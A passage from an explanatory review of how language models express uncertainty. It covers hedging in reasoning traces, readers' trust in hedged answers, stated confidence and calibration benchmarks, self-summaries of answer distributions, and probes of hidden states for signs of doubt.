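| Llama, graduate-level | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen, competition maths | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen, graduate-level | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

After training, the models sounded much more hesitant, but their estimated confidence hardly changed.

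The high scores before training are less impressive than they look. Gani and colleagues changed the faithfulness score to cover only the range of confidence that a model shows, so 0.5 is no longer the baseline. The original Qwen scored 0.91 on competition maths because its answers almost always sounded certain and the estimator almost always rated it as confident, so the score gives little evidence of whether it could hedge.

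Part of the fall in decisiveness may also come from the scoring, because the judge rated each step as a whole instead of first extracting its claims. One of its examples is a pair of questions about changing one's view, rated at 0.01. By that standard, a step such as "Did I count that twice?" would count as extremely uncertain, though it makes no claim. Reasoning training produces many such questions.

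Across the main experiments, traces understated the model's confidence more often than they overstated it. Confidence was higher than decisiveness in 65% of cases by the hidden-state score and 54% by the token score, while the resampling score gave a nearly even split. Chat models in 2024 had the opposite problem, stating everything without hedging.

The MetaFaith prompts barely changed the reasoning models' faithfulness, or how closely their wording matched their confidence. When an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was given the self-awareness prompt and a request to express uncertainty on competition maths, its faithfulness by the hidden-state score went from 0.788 to 0.780, while its accuracy rose from 63% to 77%. The prompts did change the model's reasoning, sometimes for the better.

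Even if a reasoning trace accurately reports a model's uncertainty, the final answer may leave it out. In one legal example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was asked whether a sentence overruled an earlier decision. It wrote "I'm uncertain" in its trace, then gave a settled explanation and answered "No". The answer was correct, but a user who read only the final reply would not have known that the model had expressed doubt.

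### Is there one confidence to match?

The faithfulness score for the same legal trace depends heavily on how confidence is estimated. The trace's average decisiveness was 0.565. The token score estimated confidence at 0.676, which gave a faithfulness score of 0.870. The hidden-state score estimated it at 0.726, which gave 0.747, and the resampling score estimated it at 0.880, which gave 0.615.

Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal to put into words. If so, the instruction to match wording to the model's confidence has no definite meaning. A developer could also make a model look faithful by picking the uncertainty estimator that best matches its wording.

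Some of the disagreement has a simpler explanation, because the token score is not a probability. Gani and colleagues take the five most likely next tokens, average the negative logarithms of their probabilities, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1. If the five probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is

(0.11 + 3.00 + 3.51 + 4.61 + 4.61) / (5 × 8) ≈ 0.40.

A model that gives 90% to one token has a confidence score of only 0.40. If the five tokens are equally likely, the score is 0.20. The gap between a reader's probability and this score depends on the choice of 8, which the researchers made after looking at the range of scores in early tests.

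Rescaling can't remove all the disagreement between the token score and the resampling score, because they measure different things. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token score but only 0.10 with the resampling score, and rank correlation doesn't depend on scale.

The resampling score also differs from sample agreement as Yona and colleagues use it, because each new continuation starts from the steps the model has already written. If a trace settles on 1961 in its second step, every later step may be perfectly stable even though fresh runs would give 1962 three times in ten.

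One example of the effect comes from a question about where a character in a story would look for a logbook after someone else had moved it. QwQ-32B chose the wrong place after three steps, with a resampling confidence of 1.000. The smaller DeepSeek model chose the right place after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535. QwQ-32B's short trace was easy to reproduce from its own opening, but that was little evidence of whether the model would give the same answer from scratch.

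The best reply to the objection is to choose what to measure based on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know whether the model would contradict its answer in a new conversation, the relevant measure is how much complete, separate answers agree. That quantity is definite even if it can't be read directly from inside the network. None of the three estimators measures it, so their disagreement doesn't make it less definite.

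Researchers still have to choose the conditions for sampling answers, such as the temperature. If each birth year were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the model's probability of 1961 from 0.55 to 0.73. In the human ratings that Gani and colleagues include in one of their prompts, "better than even" corresponds to 0.58 and "likely" to 0.71. The phrase closest to the model's probability would therefore change from "better than even" to "likely", even though the model had not changed. The temperature used in the product is a sensible choice, since it determines which other answers users might have received.

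Researchers should also choose the estimator before they see how well it matches the wording, because choosing it for that match would tend to make models look more faithful than they are. Liu and colleagues used sample agreement in their main experiments because other estimators had aligned poorly with decisiveness in preliminary tests. They report a comparison of the estimators separately. Sample agreement is still a good choice for other reasons.

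### What readers infer from an answer

Wording that reflects a model's uncertainty helps only if readers respond to it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not the model's own confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

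GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "True". The first experiment used the explanations the models wrote by default. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

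| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities helped indicate which answers were wrong, but very little of that information reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers, and had little knowledge of their own to judge them by. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the model's help, they agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they disagreed they did slightly worse than the model.

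In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. These phrases strongly affected readers, who gave lower probabilities to answers worded less confidently.

Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in answers with short ones (about 24 to 34 words). They were least confident when they saw only the answer and the phrase about certainty. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase. A model can therefore sound more certain by writing more, and a judge looking for hedging phrases could miss this effect.

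Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the phrase to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings in which a doubtful phrase accompanied low confidence, a moderate phrase medium confidence, and a firm phrase high confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, though they were generally still less well calibrated than the models.

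This is the most direct evidence that faithful hedging would help people, but it comes from filtering old ratings. The participants never used a model that hedged consistently. The hedges they saw were often misleading, so attentive readers had reason to discount them. After a few dozen questions with a model that hedged consistently, they might learn to rely on its hedges more.

The amount of overconfidence in the study may not carry over to everyday use either. The researchers chose questions that covered the models' range of confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who gives most answers a 0.9 probability of being correct is badly overconfident on these questions, but would be about right with a model that answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly. The choice of questions affects AUROC less directly, so the finding that readers had difficulty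 spotting wrong answers is more general.

### What developers ask for, and what hedging costs

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the guideline-level defaults in an earlier version. The rule against lying was at the higher user level.

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainties. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

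In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to have calibrated uncertainty and to convey beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than they have. A model can't always match its wording to both the evidence and its own confidence. If it is confident of a falsehood, stating the claim firmly would reflect its confidence but be poorly calibrated, while hedging would be better calibrated but understate its confidence. A developer can remove this conflict only by making the model's confidence better calibrated.

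Neither goal requires hedging every answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user spends five minutes checking each one that sounds uncertain.

| What the model hedges | Checking time | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 0 |
| Everything | 500 minutes | 20 |
| 30 answers at random | 150 minutes | about 6 |
| 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones | 150 minutes | 15 |

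The numbers are invented, but they show why whether a model hedges on the answers it is less confident in matters more than how often it hedges. The hedges Yona and colleagues obtained by prompting were closer to the random case than a user would want.

A needless hedge can lead users who don't check the answer to reject a correct one, because readers judge an answer less likely to be correct when it includes the phrase "not sure". After enough needless hedges, these users may start to ignore the phrase, even when the model's sampled answers do conflict.

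The faithfulness formula treats overstating and understating confidence as equally bad, but which does more harm depends on the question. A false assurance about a drug dose could do serious harm, while an unnecessary warning would make the user spend a few minutes checking a reference book. Most people asking for a film's release date would rather get an unhedged answer and accept an occasional mistake. A model that hedged both answers to the same degree would be equally faithful on each, but would still serve one of the users badly.

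## Whether a model can report its confidence or its alternatives in one pass

A user who finds "I think" too vague can ask the model for a percentage or for the other answers it considers possible. Either request takes a sentence or two of extra output instead of twenty repeated answers. But the model writes this without generating the other answers, so it must predict what they would be, or how often it would be wrong.

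### Asking a model to mark its own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested two such predictions, which they called P(True) and P(IK), on models built at Anthropic.

P(True) applies to an answer the model has already given. The researchers put the question and the answer into a second prompt, ask whether the proposed answer is true or false, and read the probability the model gives to the option "True". A model that would print "True" every time can still give it a probability of 0.95 for one answer and 0.6 for another. The larger models did well at judging their answers this way, and better when the prompt also showed several other answers they had sampled. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with that version, which loses the advantage of not needing samples.

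P(IK), the probability that "I know", estimates the chance that an answer drawn from the model would be right. The model is given only the question and produces the estimate through an extra output, which Kadavath and colleagues trained on the model's own record of right and wrong samples. The method therefore requires training, not just a prompt. In the birth-year example, the ideal P(IK) is 0.55 if the politician was born in 1961, 0.30 if he was born in 1962, and 0 if he was born in 1970. P(IK) doesn't depend on which year the model prints, whereas P(True) can differ between "1961" and "1962". P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

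Both scores are meant to estimate correctness. If a model answers 1955 in all twenty samples but the true year is 1961, sample agreement is 1 while the ideal P(IK) is 0.

### Percentages in the text

P(True) requires token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the percentages stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated than the same models' probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Those probabilities were a weak baseline because post-training had already made their calibration worse.

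Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models' stated confidence was usually too high and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522, against 0.605 for methods that used the model's probabilities. More capable models did better.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) still report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their token probabilities, which also needs only one pass, is much better than the stated percentage at separating right answers from wrong ones.

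Models trained to reason at length still tend to state high confidence when they are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a set of maths problems. The stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses. It was one of a few high values in most of them, including most of the wrong ones.

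A model's stated confidence may fail to reflect disagreement between its runs partly because of the order in which it writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe the model as generating a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a confidence that depends on both. If the trace concludes 1961, the model might state 95% confidence based on that reasoning, but in another run it might conclude 1962 and also state 95%. The stated confidence is itself sampled, so it may also change from run to run. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, inside the network, the signal of accuracy and the signal behind the stated confidence point in almost unrelated directions.

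### Hard tests and easy tests

How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered analysis of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, reading comprehension, logic puzzles and other tasks. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions.

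Psychologists found the same "hard-easy effect" in people in the 1970s. It can arise without a general tendency to overstate confidence. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 50% on hard ones, while its stated confidence falls only from 90% to 80%. The model is then underconfident by 5 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 30 on the hard ones, because its stated confidence changes too little with difficulty.

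To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues asked each model to guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and the age already reached. The model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US mortality tables give the real probability. For a guess of k and a range of r years, it is

p = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

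where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i and qᵢ the chance of dying at that age. The table gives averages for the five models sold as reasoning models and the six others.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of being in range | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

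A slope of 1 would mean that confidence does not vary with difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average stated confidence of about 80%. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05.

These results show that a reasoning model can state a sensible probability when the outcome itself is uncertain and a published table describes that uncertainty. Nobody can know when a particular man will die, but a model can work out the odds as an actuary would. The birth-year question has a definite answer, so the model has to estimate how likely its own memory is to be wrong.

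Newer models show the same dependence on difficulty. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them a short quiz on reading values from pictures of charts and tables.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
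| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Four of the six models were underconfident on this easy test. Gemini was the least accurate and almost the most confident. The quiz has only 34 questions, each in three variants, so gaps of a few points mean little, but Gemini's gap of 13.5 points is harder to explain by chance.

In the main experiment, models acted as agents that searched folders of financial documents. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so users couldn't rely on it to choose which answers to check.

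### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest public record of stated confidence comes from a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes the procedure, in which each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error is a root mean square, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the root. In the earlier example with gaps of 0.15 and 0.05, it would be

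√(0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05²) = 0.12,

slightly more than the 0.11 from a plain average, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. The top models on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test in December 2026 did much better. The last column in the table is calculated from the other two. Calibration error is a root mean square, which is never smaller than the plain average, so a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error.

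| Place on the leaderboard | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Third | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Last | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |

A model that stated 92% confidence on every question would have an error of 37 if it were as accurate as the top model and 89 if it were as accurate as the bottom one, which is very close to the errors those two models actually have. Most of the improvement from bottom to top could therefore come from getting more questions right, with no change in how models state their confidence. The second-placed model must be doing something different, because its average confidence can't be above 67%, even though it is about as accurate as the third.

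The test also makes models look worse than they are. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so a model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those questions was counted as confidently wrong. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the questions and revised faulty ones, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose by 30 points and the error fell by 29, from 74 to 45, which is still very large. The two changes were almost equal, as one would expect if the model's confidence did not change.

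How the questions were selected adds to the effect. According to Scale Labs, human reviewers considered a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. This filter removed questions that those models answered confidently and correctly but could keep ones they answered confidently and wrongly, which mostly penalises those models and similar ones.

### Whether the number separates right from wrong

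Calibration error can also mislead because it doesn't measure accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but states the same confidence has an error of 100%.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, partly avoids this because it rewards both accuracy and lower confidence in wrong answers. In ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026), 15 commercial models answered each of 200 private four-option questions three times and stated a probability for the option they chose. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Picking at random and stating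 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, the best of the group. Five models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The GPT-5 family scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at the standard and high settings.

A fairer baseline for an accurate model is to give its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. With accuracy a, that scores a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so a constant 82.7% would have scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, which shows that its confidence varied with correctness. A human volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, while a constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208. The volunteer was much better at judging which answers to doubt, but this was one person, who also had internet access and a minute per question.

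The four options in the unknowable questions were probably not equally plausible, since models answered far more than a quarter of the questions correctly. The models' stated confidence of 25% was sensible, but the benchmark counted it as underconfidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score here but was the most overconfident model on the chart quiz. Neither result predicts the other, so a developer choosing a model for its stated confidence would need to test it on the kind of question its users will ask.

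None of these tests compares a model's stated confidence with the spread of its answers. The MACE results did, and Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence hardly changed as its samples agreed less. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, allows the comparison on more capable models. In *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and also asked them each question 100 times. All the models overstated their confidence. For o1-preview, the best calibrated, how often an answer appeared among the 100 roughly matched its accuracy, so the samples held information that the stated percentage only partly conveyed.

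### Describing the other answers

A confidence percentage does not show what the model's other possible answers are. Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple asked whether a model could write a short summary of its own answer distribution, and devised a score called SelfReflect to judge such summaries.

They call a summary ideal if it is as useful as the samples themselves for predicting what the model will say next. In symbols, with A for a set of sampled answers, S for the summary and B for one further answer from the same model,

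I(A; B) = I(S; B).

Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to a fill-in-the-blank test. They draw a new answer, hide one word, and ask a second model, the judge, to guess the word from the rest of the answer. The judge does this once with 50 sampled answers in its prompt and once with only the summary. If the summary is ideal, the judge's two sets of probabilities are identical. The score is the distance between them, averaged over words, answers and questions, and lower is better.

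If an ideal judge read samples that split 55%, 30% and 15% between 1961, 1962 and 1955, it would give those years the same probabilities in a new answer, "He was born in ___". If it read only "He was born in 1961", it would give nearly all its probability to 1961, and about 0.45 of the probability would have to move to match the split in the samples. If it read the summary "Most likely 1961, possibly 1962 or 1955", it might give the three years 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and only 0.10 would have to move.

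The SelfReflect score can detect fine differences between summaries. Kirchhof and colleagues compared good summaries with ones that were accurate but left out some possibilities, and SelfReflect scored the good one higher on 94.2% of questions. A language model asked to rate the summaries did so on 47.9%, no better than chance. On questions where the samples conflicted, the language model rated the summary with the alternatives above the majority answer alone only a quarter of the time, which is a reason for caution in using language models to judge this kind of honesty. SelfReflect's rankings also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

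They then tested 16 instruction-tuned models and four reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of three trivia-style datasets. The baseline was the model's greedy answer, with no mention of alternatives. For the one-pass methods, they told the model to summarise all the possible answers, either directly or after reasoning about them. For the sampling method, they drew 10 or 20 actual answers and had the same model summarise those. The table shows scores multiplied by 1,000.

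| Model | Greedy answer | One-pass summary | One-pass summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | – | 105 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | – | 96 | 86 | 85 |

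The one-pass summaries did not consistently beat an answer that ignored the alternatives. The few gains were 1 or 2 points, all in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and reasoning about the possibilities made the summary worse for most large models. Summaries of 20 samples beat the greedy answer for every model except the smallest, where they tied. The same network wrote both kinds of summary, so it could describe a spread of answers when given samples, but it lacked access to that spread in one pass.

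### Why the plain answer is hard to beat

The greedy answer does well because many questions have no alternatives to report. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions, and Gemma 3 27B did so on 71%. If all 50 sampled answers are "Paris", then "Paris" summarizes them perfectly, and mentioning Marseille would make the summary worse.

With Qwen2.5 72B, the two approaches failed in opposite ways. On 46% of questions, the samples contained several different answers but the greedy reply gave only one. On another 36% of questions, the samples agreed but the summary written after reasoning offered several possibilities. If 46% of questions had conflicting samples, about 54% had unanimous ones, and the summaries offered several possibilities on roughly two thirds of those. A summary that offers several possibilities is therefore weak evidence that the samples conflict. Even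 if the model wrote such a summary for every question with conflicting samples, only 46 of every 82 such summaries, or 56%, would reflect a real conflict.

The instruction may partly explain this result. Someone told to list all the possible answers to a question will usually find some, and a model may read the request as being about what could be true instead of what it would say in another run. Kirchhof and colleagues worked hard on their prompts, but they tested open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. Larger, newer models may do better, as they have at stating percentages.

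SelfReflect also has limits as a measure. Its scores need a baseline to be interpretable, because even good summaries score well above zero. On a separate set of questions, people who read Qwen2.5 72B's samples and summarised them by hand scored 90, and the model's own summaries of its samples scored 88. SelfReflect also ignores length, so pasting 50 answers together would probably get an excellent score. It is noisy on single questions. For multiple-choice answers with exact percentages, where the true distance is known, the language-model rater ranked the summaries of individual questions more accurately than SelfReflect did, and the two tied only on averages over 1,000 questions.

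It also measures faithfulness to the model's own distribution, whether or not that distribution includes the truth. Still, summaries that named the alternatives contained the correct answer more often than greedy answers did. On Natural Questions, the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of greedy answers, 72.2% of one-pass summaries, 74.1% of summaries written after reasoning, and 76.0% of summaries based on samples. A text that names more candidates has more chances to include the right one, but the summaries written after reasoning were the longest and contained it less often than those based on samples.

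Drawing ten actual samples took 3.65 seconds per question, compared with 1.59 seconds for the one-pass summary and 2.48 seconds for the summary with reasoning. The summary therefore saves a second or two on short factual questions. It would save far more on a problem that takes a reasoning model ten minutes.

### Lists of answers with probabilities

A user can also ask for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. Tian and colleagues found that having a model produce several guesses before giving its confidence improved calibration. Michael and colleagues had models give a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the probabilities when they did not add up to 1, so that 0.9 and 0.6 would become 0.6 and 0.4. Both studies checked the probabilities against the correct answers, so they do not show whether a model that lists 1962 at 30% would say 1962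 in three runs out of ten.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists to get more varied output. Post-trained models tend to give the same few replies to open requests, which the paper attributes partly to human raters' preference for familiar text. A model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one almost every time, but it produces five different ones when asked for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was when models were asked directly.

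That success is a reason to expect the listed probabilities to differ from how often the model gives each answer when asked directly. Suppose a model tells one joke in 18 of 20 separate conversations, then lists it at 30%. The list is useful here because it differs from what the model normally says. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that it recovers some of the wider distribution the model had before post-training. This helps a writer who wants ideas, but the list would exaggerate the chance that a new conversation would contradict a birth year the model has just given.

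Asking for a list also biases the answers. A model asked for five answers will produce five, even if it would output "Paris" every time it was asked for one, and each entry depends on the earlier ones because the model avoids repeats. The SelfReflect results are the closest available test of whether a model can weigh these entries correctly without sampling, and they suggest that open models of that generation could not.

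A listed probability could also mean either the chance that an answer is correct or how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a model is asked to name a 1995 physics Nobel laureate, and it names Perl 45% of the time and Reines 45% of the time. It could fairly list both at nearly 100%, since each answer is correct, or both at 45%, since that is how often it gives each one. A prompt can specify which meaning is wanted. If it asks for frequencies, anyone can check them by requesting the list in one conversation and the plain answer in 50 others, although 50 answers would estimate a frequency of 55% only to within about 14 percentage points either way.

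## Signs of doubt in the model's internal states

The open models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested could not describe the spread of their own answers without sampling those answers first. The network may still compute information about that spread, or about the chance of error, that does not appear in the text. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can look for this information by recording the numbers the network produces at every step.

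### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list typically has about 4,000 entries. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that turns a hidden state into a prediction:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To predict correctness, researchers have the model answer a few thousand questions, record a hidden state for each answer, and mark the answers right or wrong. They then fit w and b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model itself does not change.

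The test must use new questions, because a probe with 4,000 weights could fit even random labels on 2,000 examples. Once fitted, the probe takes almost no extra computation, whereas semantic entropy usually requires generating about ten extra answers.

### Predicting the samples without drawing them

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict the spread of a model's answers instead of their correctness. For each question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 and labelled their semantic entropy as high or low. The probe predicted that label from one hidden state in a single greedy run, so training it did not require knowing the correct answers.

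On short answers, the probes predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well when applied at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

Some of the highest scores are misleading because they came from a biomedical dataset with many yes/no questions. Answers to these questions have few possible meanings, so a probe could score well just by recognising the question type. In a better test, Llama 2 7B was given a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages.

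Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers. On kinds of questions absent from the training data, these probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher than probes trained on correctness. Actually sampling ten answers from the model still worked better than using the probes.

### Correct answers that a model rarely or never gives

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probe read the hidden state at the token that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 when the probe read the end of the reply. A probe can also compare several answers to the same question.

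Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions. In one such group, the model gave the same wrong answer to each question in at least half the samples and the right answer at least once. Majority voting fails on these questions by definition, so any method that sometimes picks the right answer will beat it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Inside-Out*. They pair right answers with wrong ones and define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. If a probe ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's output probabilities, they call this *hidden knowledge*. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

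One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. For Gemma 2 9B, the table shows three scores for each candidate answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
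| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the candidates perfectly but gives "Volvo" a probability of only 0.08. A user who saw only that answer and its score would have rejected it.

On average, the probe ordered 40% more pairs correctly than the best output score did. For example, if the output score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would order 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Training may explain some of the gap, since the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same kinds and the output scores were not.

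On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it first on about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. Chance could explain some of those successes. If a question had nine different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first one time in ten. The Volvo question had only four different wrong answers, but questions about who someone married probably produce many more.

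Using a probe to choose among a model's answers improves accuracy only slightly, because the choice is limited to answers the model has produced. Selecting the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, while voting reached 22.0%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Familiar names and unknown facts

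Probes find patterns in hidden states, but researchers can also change those states and see how this affects the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using "features", which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

This model has a circuit, active by default, that makes it respond that it has too little information. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the circuit and the model answers. When the question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

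The same thing can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. Suppose a politician's name is common in the training text but the birth year is not. The familiar name may switch off the refusal, and the model then gives a plausible year as fluently as it would a fact it had learned well. An unhedged answer may therefore show only that the name was familiar. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

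### A direction that makes answers sound unsure

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for what controls how doubtful a model's wording sounds. They averaged the model's hidden states over questions it answered with heavy hedging, did the same for questions it answered firmly, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound firmer. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

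Hedging in the answers was only loosely related to semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples vary in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals explain part of the low PopQA figure. The model declined to answer 43% of those questions, and repeated "I don't know" answers sound very unsure but have low semantic entropy because they agree with each other.

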